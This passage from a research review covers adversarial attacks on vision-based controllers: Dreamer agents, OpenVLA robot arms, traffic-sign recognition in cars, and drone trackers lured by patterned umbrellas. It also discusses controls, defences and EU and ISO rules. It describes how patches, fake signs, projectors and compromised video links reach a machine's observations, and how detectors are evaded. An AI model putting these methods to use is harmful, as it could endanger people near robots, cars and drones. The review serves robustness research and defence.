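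When every frame was perturbed, R2-Dreamer had the best average score on both benchmarks. It scored 0.87 on MetaWorld and 0.82 on the control tasks under random noise, and averaged 0.56 and 0.38 under the five attacks. Dreamer-Pro was the weakest agent on both, scoring 0.63 and 0.60 under random noise alone. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suggest that R2-Dreamer's training, which discourages different parts of the internal state from carrying the same information, keeps errors from spreading. They didn't test this separately.

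### Half the episode, or every nth frame

The timing tests covered only four of the control tasks. The table gives the results for R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-InfoNCE. The paper's averages count random noise as a sixth attack, which makes the agents look more robust, so the table lists noise in a separate column.

| Frames perturbed | Attack rate | R2-Dreamer, noise | R2-Dreamer, mean of five attacks | Dreamer-InfoNCE, noise | Dreamer-InfoNCE, mean of five attacks |
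|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| First half | 50% | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Second half | 50% | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Every second frame | 50% | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Every fourth frame | 25% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Every sixth frame | 17% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The abstract describes early or frequent perturbations as especially harmful, and the table supports the claim about early ones. Among the three rows with a 50% attack rate, the attack on the first half of the episode did the most damage to both agents. The dynamics attack also did more damage to all four agents in the first half than in the second.

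Zhang, Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that early errors stay in the agent's memory. The result fits that explanation, but it could also occur in an agent without a memory. In these tasks the agent collects reward at every step, so an attack in the second half can't reduce the reward already collected. An attack in the first half can leave a walking robot on the ground, and it must get up before it can collect much more. To separate the two causes, one could stop the attack halfway, replace the agent's memory with one computed from clean images of the same states, and compare the rest of the episode with a run that keeps the corrupted memory.

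The damage falls as fewer frames are perturbed. Compared with random noise on the same schedule, R2-Dreamer lost 0.40 when every frame was perturbed, 0.18 when every second frame was, and 0.02 when every fourth frame was. Halving the attack rate roughly halved the damage, and halving it again cut the remaining damage to about a ninth. For Dreamer-InfoNCE, the corresponding losses were 0.43, 0.22 and 0.05.

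Such a sharp fall suggests that these agents tolerate small disturbances and, given three clean frames in a row, correct most of an error before the next one arrives. Zhang, Tan and colleagues likewise conclude that clean observations can partly restore the internal state if they come often enough. Steady fading of the memory doesn't explain the fall, because in the one-number model above, the average error is proportional to the attack rate whatever the value of a.

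That is reassuring only against an attacker who perturbs frames on a fixed schedule. In Pong, Kos and Song's well-timed perturbations succeeded where evenly spaced ones failed. Zhang, Tan and colleagues had access to each agent's critic but didn't try using it to time perturbations, so their results don't show how a few well-timed perturbations would affect a world-model agent.

### Filters against an attacker who knows about them

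Zhang, Tan and colleagues also tried three filters on the perturbed images: JPEG compression, a median filter and added Gaussian noise. They measured how much of the lost performance each one restored:

recovery = (return with filter − return without filter) / (clean return − return without filter)

If an agent normally scores 900, an attack lowers its score to 300, and a filter raises it to 450, the recovery is 0.25. A negative value means the filter lowered the score further. Here, "recovery" refers to performance while the attack continues, not after it stops.

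None of the filters removed the vulnerability. JPEG compression and median filtering restored the most performance, averaged over eight tasks, when the attacker ignored the filter. They also lost the most when the attacker computed gradients through the filter or an approximation of it. Added noise lost less, but only because it had restored little, and in some cases it made performance worse.

The benefit also varied with the task. It was greatest when a robot had to slide a plate, where the objects remain recognisable when blurred, and smallest when the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. The pole is thin and the agent must react quickly to small changes in its angle, so a filter that smooths away the perturbation may also remove detail the agent needs.

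### Restoring the exact state of a robot

Robots can become stuck after a disturbance even when nobody attacks them. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked a joint of a simulated robot for a set number of steps, then released it and let the VLA carry on. The longer the fault had lasted, the less often the robot finished its task. A low success rate after an attack is therefore weak evidence that the attacker's optimisation had a lasting effect, because any disturbance of the same size and length might have lowered the rate as much.

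Wu and colleagues designed their experiment to settle this. They attacked OpenVLA-OFT with patches made by EDPA, the image-encoder attack that Xu, Koh and colleagues introduced, and pasted them into the images from both the main and wrist cameras. Each patch was 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image. In their set-up the policy acts only on the current observation and has no memory like Dreamer's, so any effect that persists after the patch is removed must lie in the physical state of the arm, its controller and the objects.

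They first measured the usual attack, with the patch in view for the whole run, over 100 episodes in each of two LIBERO suites:

| Suite | Clean | Random patch | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 91% | 80% | 9% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 94% | 95% | 20% |

To measure what remains, they let the attack run for a while, saved the state of the simulator, removed the patch and let the unchanged policy continue with the steps it had left. This works only if a restored simulation continues exactly as the original would have done. The standard LIBERO snapshot turned out to omit three things:

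- The gripper's controller keeps an internal command. Leaving it out changed the first action after restoration by 0.148 on the policy's normalised scale.
- Some variables determine where fixtures stand and how the simulator draws them. Without these, pixels could differ by up to 198 levels out of 255, although the saved physics was identical.
- The policy's next decision depends on the image and joint positions recorded at the moment of saving, so Wu and colleagues stored those too.

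With all three restored, a replay matched the original run in its actions, the step at which it ended and its outcome. Without this check, the restoration itself could have explained a difference of a few points between conditions.

They also had to define when an attack begins, since a patch can be in view for some time before it affects the policy's actions. They compared the policy's actions with and without the patch at the start of each eight-movement action chunk. The attack begins at the first chunk where the patch changes the action by more than the 95th percentile of the changes a random patch causes, as long as it does so again at the next chunk. The median onset was step 10 in LIBERO-Goal and step 58 in LIBERO-Long, about half a second and three seconds into the run.

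### Three controls for a lasting effect

Wu and colleagues compared the patch with three other disturbances. Each tests a different explanation for why a robot might fail to recover.

A random patch of the same size and in the same place as the adversarial patch hides the same part of the scene. If it does as much lasting harm, the cause is what the patch hides, rather than its pattern.

The deviation-matched control needs no patch. At each chunk, Wu and colleagues measured how far the EDPA patch had moved the action from what the policy would have done with a clean image, averaged over all the numbers in the action. In a separate run, they took the policy's clean action and added an error of the same average size in a random direction:

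error = ρ · u / m(u)

Here ρ is the size of the adversarial error, u is the random direction and m(u) is the average absolute value of its entries. If the random error does as much harm as the adversarial one, the size of the errors is enough to explain the result.

Random errors partly cancel over time, whereas the patch might keep pushing the arm in the same direction. The fixed-direction control therefore draws one random direction per episode and uses it for every chunk.

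The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot still finished its task. The chunk count starts at the onset, and each chunk lasts 0.4 seconds.

| Suite | Disturbance stops | EDPA patch | Fixed direction | Deviation-matched | Random patch | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | At onset | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 77 |
| Long | 1 chunk later | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 75 |
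| Long | 2 chunks later | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 74 |
| Long | 5 chunks later | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 69 |
| Goal | At onset | 96.8% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 93 |
| Goal | 1 chunk later | 93.5% | 96.7% | 94.6% | 97.8% | 92 |
| Goal | 2 chunks later | 75.0% | 92.4% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 92 |
| Goal | 5 chunks later | 39.3% | 85.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 89 |

Removing the patch two seconds after onset saved only 25 of 69 LIBERO-Long episodes, compared with 60 under the most damaging control. Chance does not plausibly explain this gap of 50.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3). A few unusual tasks don't explain it either, since the gap was positive in all ten LIBERO-Long tasks and in nine of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, and zero in the remaining one. The robot finished every episode in the comparison when nothing disturbed it.

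These figures also directly measure action gaps. In the EDPA column, the shortfall from 100% is the sum of the gaps up to the point where the attack stops. In LIBERO-Long, this sum reaches 0.64 by the fifth chunk. Because the policy and the simulator are deterministic, an episode is either recoverable or not at any given moment. The steady decline down the column may therefore consist of many episodes that each become unrecoverable abruptly, at a different critical moment.

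### What the controls leave open

Wu and colleagues don't claim to know why the adversarial errors are so hard to recover from. The direction of those errors was unusually stable, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the difficulty, because the robot usually recovered from the fixed-direction control, which was even more stable. In LIBERO-Long, the adversarial errors in consecutive chunks had an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.37 for the random patch, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

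One remaining possibility is that the patch pushes the arm in a direction that matters for the task, while a random direction seldom does. The controls match the average error over all the numbers in an action, but some of those numbers matter more than others, as Wang and colleagues' targeted attack on OpenVLA showed. An attack that concentrates its error on the gripper's position could do much more harm than a random error of the same average size. A control that kept the size of the adversarial error in each number but reversed its sign would help test this.

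The description of the controls also leaves some doubt about whether the random direction stays the same for all eight movements in a chunk. If it varies, the errors would partly cancel, making the fixed-direction control milder than its name suggests.

"Unrecoverable" has a limited meaning here, because every failed run ended when the robot ran out of steps, and no object left the workspace. Under attack, the arm was in contact with the scene for an average of 8.9 steps in LIBERO-Long, compared with 3.9 with the random patch and 0.5 without a patch, but in LIBERO-Goal it hardly touched anything. The attack therefore seems to have left the robot in states that this policy handled badly but from which the task was still possible. A better policy, or the same policy with more time, might have finished from there. Wu and colleagues didn't extend the time limit, so it is unclear whether the robot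 was slow or stuck.

They repeated part of the experiment on the original OpenVLA, which chooses one movement at a time. After an attack as long as five chunks in LIBERO-Long, it recovered in only 3.0% of 33 episodes, compared with 42.4% after a random patch. The lasting effect therefore doesn't depend on planning in chunks. But here they compared the attack only with a random patch, which also did a lot of damage, so the size or direction of the errors could still explain the difference for this model. The two models also share most of their network.

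### Training a policy to recover, and the cost of delay

Wu and colleagues then trained a small add-on to OpenVLA-OFT, called a recovery adapter, on states that attacks had produced. They kept only states from which the original policy succeeded once the patch was gone and failed if the patch stayed. In each of these, the adapted policy received the image with the patch and learned to give the action that the original policy gave without it:

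minimise the average of ‖π_adapted(image with patch) − π_original(clean image)‖₁

An extra term, computed on clean examples, preserved the policy's normal behaviour. The test used new patches and switched on the adapter either one or five chunks after the onset. The patch stayed in view throughout, so unlike the experiment above, this test required the adapted policy to resist the patch as well as recover from the damage already done.

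Wu and colleagues compared the adapter with a version trained only on states from the shortest attacks, with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning (which pastes patches onto images from normal runs), and with training on images with altered brightness and colour. The table shows how often the robot finished its task:

| Training | Long, on after 1 chunk | Long, on after 5 | Goal, on after 1 chunk | Goal, on after 5 |
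|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Altered brightness and colour | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
| Recovery adapter, shortest attacks only | 41.0% | 21.8% | 84.5% | 40.5% |
| Recovery adapter | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

A delay of 1.6 seconds cut the adapter's success rate by more than half in both suites. Training on attack-induced states had no clear benefit over ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, and Wu and colleagues don't claim one. The test had only 26 episodes in LIBERO-Long and 28 in LIBERO-Goal, too few to detect small differences between methods, but the drop in success from the delay was much larger than any difference among the three methods that used patches in training.

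The adapter's rates are probably optimistic. Wu and colleagues evaluated it on states from which the original policy could recover. They switched it on at a set time after the onset, which they had identified by comparing actions with and without the patch. A robot in use has no patch-free copy of the scene to compare against, so it would need a detector, which would add to the delay. Delay also limits perfect removal of the patch, which saved fewer than four episodes in ten when it came two seconds after the onset.

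### A short attack is not a scattered one

Both studies perturb only part of an episode, but Wu and colleagues tested only uninterrupted attacks. The patch was in every image the policy received until they removed it, so each error started from the arm position left by the previous one, with no clean observation in between. Their result shows that a continuous attack of a few seconds can make a task fail, but it is not direct evidence about a patch that appears in one chunk out of four.

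The early rows of their table suggest that such a patch would often fail. In LIBERO-Goal, the robot still recovered in 93.5% of episodes when the attack stopped one chunk after its onset, and Dreamer-type agents lost little performance when clean frames separated the perturbed ones. But LIBERO-Goal attacks usually began before the arm had reached an object. One wrong chunk while the gripper is closing on an object could do much more harm. Neither study included a search for that moment.

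Wu and colleagues' evidence also comes from one family of patches, pasted digitally into two suites of simulated tasks. On a physical robot, a patch would change in size and angle as the wrist camera moved, so the adversarial errors might be less consistent than in the simulator. Recovery might also be harder, because a collision or a dropped object could do damage that the simulated runs never showed.

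## What the attacks imply for machines in use

Most of the attacks described so far took place in an emulator or simulator, where the attacker could edit the images directly. Someone who wants to disturb a car, a drone or a factory robot must first get the perturbation into its observations. How they do this limits what the perturbation can look like and when it can appear.

### Four ways to reach an observation

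The easiest way to attack a machine in use is to put an object in front of its camera, such as a sticker, a poster or a printed umbrella. The attacker can strongly change one region of the frame but not the rest, and the light, distance and viewing angle all alter the pattern before the camera records it. The perturbation lasts as long as the object stays in view, so the attacker can't pick individual frames. Placement still gives some control over timing. For example, a patch hidden under the second object a robot has to pick up comes into view only when the robot lifts that object.

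Projected light is easier to switch on and off at a chosen moment, but it can only brighten a scene. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) point out in *FlyTrap*, a study of attacks on drones, that projection depends on the lighting and needs a flat surface nearby, which makes it unreliable outdoors. An attacker can also shine a projector straight into a drone's cameras, and *FlyTrap* gives the range of one such attack as about 6 metres.

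Attackers can also interfere with the sensor itself. Sound can disturb the motion sensors that stabilise a camera, and false laser pulses can make a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detect objects that aren't there. This interference can also start and stop on demand, but its effects are usually coarse, such as blur or a phantom obstacle.

The remaining route is the data link between the camera and the policy, which an attacker might reach through compromised software or an unprotected video stream. Only this route lets an attacker read every frame, leave most of them unchanged, and shift each pixel in the rest by one or two intensity levels, as the well-timed sparse attacks on Atari agents require. It is the only one of the four routes that requires breaking into the machine.

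### Stickers and fake signs on the road

Most attempts to hide road signs from production cars have failed. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that attacked OpenVLA, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They re-created three published sticker attacks, computed each on two public object detectors, and applied them to a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. For each combination, they drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away.

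Every car recognised the unaltered signs. The stickers never hid the sign in 28 of the 30 combinations and hid it every time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both of those two combinations involved the same car and the stop sign. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on models the attacker had no access to. Three runs are weak evidence about any one combination, since an attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. But 84 failures in 90 runs are good evidence that these attacks don't transfer to cars in general.

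Part of the reason may be that three of the cars keep signs in memory, as Wang, Xie and colleagues found. They showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The car kept the sign in memory until it had passed the sign's position. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker must work at every moment when the car might recognise the sign, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. If the car has ten independent chances to recognise a sign, a sticker that works 90% of the time at each chance hides the sign on only 35% of approaches, while a fake sign that works 10% of the time at each chance appears on 65%. When Wang, Xie and colleagues accounted for this memory, the success rates of some white-box attacks on research models fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less.

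The memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it also withstood every attack and the only car that the stickers fooled had it. The low speed, which was the limit in the rooftop car park used for the tests, may also have made the sign harder to hide. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph, so it has fewer chances to recognise the sign at the higher speed.

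Fake signs have worked much better, as this reasoning predicts. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes tests on two commercial systems, with ten drives past the sign in each scenario. The car displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "Children Crossing" warning in 97% of runs. In both studies, the researchers judged success by what the car displayed, so the results don't show whether a car would brake for a fake sign or drive through a hidden one.

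### Pulling a drone closer with an umbrella

Researchers have measured how drones move under attack. A drone that follows a person draws a box around them in each image and flies so that the box keeps its original size. If the box shrinks, the software treats the person as further away and moves the drone closer. Xie and colleagues printed umbrellas with patterns that make the tracking network shrink its box to a small part of the umbrella.

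With white-box access, the best patterns brought the drone to within half a metre in every trial, from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. But an operator carried the drone forward, rather than flying it, until the box had returned to its original size, so the trials didn't test the drone's flight behaviour or any safety features.

They then tested three commercial drones in free flight, without access to the drones' software. The table shows how often each drone came within a given distance over ten flights:

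| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m, or crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

Xie and colleagues used a net gun with a range of nine metres to capture the DJI Mini in a demonstration. In one flight, the drone was moving forward at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5. At that speed, it would cover 12 metres in just over two seconds.

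It isn't clear how much of this effect required an optimised pattern. Only one of the umbrellas fooled the commercial drones, and its pattern looks like a standing person. In video tests against the tracker it was designed for, that type of pattern scored 42.0% on the paper's measure of how far the box shrank, while an ordinary photograph of the tracked person scored 46.3%. The main results include no commercial drone flights with a photograph or a plain umbrella. The printed-patch trials on robot arms also lacked such a control.

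All these results come from researchers' own trials. They show what an attacker could do, but not whether or how often anyone has used such a perturbation to cause harm outside research. A real case might also be hard to recognise. A missed stop sign would look like an ordinary recognition error, and investigators could trace it to a sticker only if the sticker was still there and someone thought to test it.

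### Would an attacker bother?

Someone who can put a sticker on a stop sign can also take the sign down. Someone who controls a robot's video stream can show it an old recording, and an attacker inside its software may be able to command the motors directly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attack rules as a security problem should give at least one realistic example that fits them. Many of the attacks on Atari agents would struggle to meet this standard, because they require access to the data link, and an attacker with that access could also use simpler attacks. Tekgul and Marchal made a similar complaint about attacks that rewrite an agent's memory.

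A person on the ground can't reach a drone 12 metres away, but an umbrella with an adversarial pattern can bring it within range of a net. The person might be acting in self-defence, since stalkers use drones that follow people too. An umbrella also attracts little attention. In a survey of 200 people by Xie and colleagues, 78.6% saw nothing abnormal about using one on a dry day, and only 5.9% found the pattern suspicious. A sticker that hides a stop sign from cars also has an advantage over removing the sign, because human drivers still see the sign and nobody replaces it.

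A fake 5 km/h sign is a less convincing example, because an ordinary counterfeit would probably fool the car as well. An optimised pattern is useful only if people don't recognise it as a sign. The objection therefore has to be judged separately for each attack. Few outsiders could make tiny pixel changes, but a perturbation can sometimes do what simpler methods can't.

### What worst cases say about ordinary failures

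Another objection is that ordinary conditions such as fog and dirt aren't chosen to exploit a network's weaknesses, as adversarial images are. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial causes of error from natural ones, such as conditions that differ from the training data. A network that resists tiny computed changes to an image may still fail when the camera is tilted.

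What an attack implies for machines in use depends on what the attacker searches over. A search over real situations, such as where obstacles stand at the start of a run, can find failures that would eventually happen without an attacker. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that adversarial testing is valuable because standard tests of reinforcement learning agents are very inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures. By contrast, a search over pixel patterns mostly finds images that no camera would record by chance.

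Even so, pixel attacks are relevant to ordinary failures. They can show when a wrong action would be harmful, and the harm is the same if glare causes the mistake. The random-patch controls are also informative, since an ordinary object in the wrong place might make a robot fail too. Pixel attacks can't show how likely such mistakes are in normal use. Estimating that requires testing under normal conditions.

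### What a robustness claim must specify

It means little to say that a controller is "robust to adversarial attacks" without describing the attacks. Earlier results show how leaving out any part of the description can mislead:

| Part of the claim | What the developer should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The norm, size and pixel scale, per frame or per episode; for a patch, its size and permitted positions | In Pong, SA-DQN won every point at 3/255 and lost nearly every point at 5/255 |
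| Access | What the attacker knows and can query | White-box FGSM drove Pong agents below −19; perturbations from a substitute left them with 18 to 20 points |
| Attack rate | The share of the policy's inputs that the attacker alters | If a robot plans eight movements from one picture, altering one picture in eight can affect them all |
| Timing | A fixed schedule, or moments the attacker chooses | In Pong, about 120 well-timed perturbations did far more damage than 125 evenly spaced ones |
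| Duration | The longest uninterrupted attack | In LIBERO-Long, the robot recovered in 78% of episodes if the attack stopped at onset, and in 36% if it stopped two seconds later |
| Adaptive testing | Whether the attacker knew the defence | One detector flagged 60.7% of umbrella attacks, but only 2.8% after the attackers adapted to it |
| Outcome afterwards | Whether the machine finishes its task, and how long it takes | Wu and colleagues' robot often failed even after they removed the patch |

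A complete claim might read: "We tested printed patches up to 18 cm wide, placed anywhere on the table and computed with full knowledge of the policy and its detector. The attacker could show the patch at any moment, for up to two seconds without a break. In 500 runs the arm hit nobody, and in 95% of them it finished its task within a minute of the patch's removal." This invented claim covers only the attacks that the developer tried. A certificate would cover every attack within the budget, but none of the certificates described earlier covers a printed patch.

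The claim lists collisions separately because an average can hide them. Suppose one delivery robot earns 100 points per run, except that once in 10,000 runs it crashes and earns −1,000. Its average return is 99.89. A more cautious robot never crashes and earns 98, so a developer who compares average returns will choose the one that crashes. A test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of including no crash, and from that result the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below about 0.3%. An attacker who can recreate the conditions for a crash may be able to cause one on every run, even if crashes are rare in normal use.

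### Independent sensors, action limits and fallback controllers

A designer can also try to limit the harm when the policy makes a mistake. An independent sensor helps if the attack doesn't affect it and the machine responds when the sensor and the policy disagree. For example, a drone could stop when a range sensor detects something 2 metres ahead, whatever the size of the tracking box.

Adding a second input to the same network gives much weaker protection, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues found when they attacked only one of a model's two image encoders. One object can also affect two sensors at once, as Cao and others showed in 2021 by attacking a driving system's camera and lidar.

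Action limits restrict what the policy can command, such as by capping an arm's speed or keeping it inside a fixed area. They apply whatever caused the error, so they don't need to detect an attack. They remove some of the worst actions available, but they can't prevent harm from an action that is normally acceptable. For example, continuing at 30 mph is usually fine but becomes dangerous when the car has failed to recognize a stop sign.

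A fallback controller takes over when something seems wrong, for example by stopping a robot arm or making a drone hover. It must not depend on the perturbed images, and it has to act early, since a delay of 1.6 seconds more than halved the success of Wu and colleagues' recovery adapter. Detectors can also raise false alarms. In tests by Xie and colleagues, one detector raised an alarm 66.3% of the time when the person held an ordinary umbrella, and 52.4% of the time under attacks adapted to evade it. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm but can be dangerous for a car on a motorway, and an attacker might trigger the fallback on purpose.

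The drone trials are weak evidence that checking the tracker's state helps prevent crashes. The DJI Mini never crashed, and Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack the Mini's checks. But the lighter drones also started much closer to the person.

### What official texts require

The European Union's AI Act mentions adversarial examples. *Article 15*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A separate paragraph on errors and faults mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. The article sets no perturbation budget or test. It requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in the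 instructions for use, but not its robustness.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Manufacturers can generally keep selling a design that was on the market before the relevant date, unless they change it significantly.

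Article 15 does not apply directly to many of the machines discussed here. Section B of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists laws that include the approval rules for road vehicles and the civil aviation rules that cover drones, and only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products under those laws. The 2026 regulation moved machinery, and with it most factory robots, to the same section. The law firm Cooley explains that this spares manufacturers from complying with two overlapping sets of rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

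*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a common vocabulary for describing attacks. According to the OECD's catalogue entry on the document (2026), its taxonomy covers the stages of a model's life cycle at which attacks occur and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Under this taxonomy, access to the model's parameters counts as knowledge, while budget, timing and duration describe capabilities. A developer could use the taxonomy to describe the attacks in a robustness claim, but would still have to decide which ones the controller must withstand.

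ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, and ISO describes it as a basis for arguing that a system poses no unreasonable risk. A manufacturer could use attack results in such an argument, because a missed stop sign is an inadequate output whether a sticker or sunlight caused it. But the published scope concerns unsafe behaviour in general and sets no level of resistance to attack.
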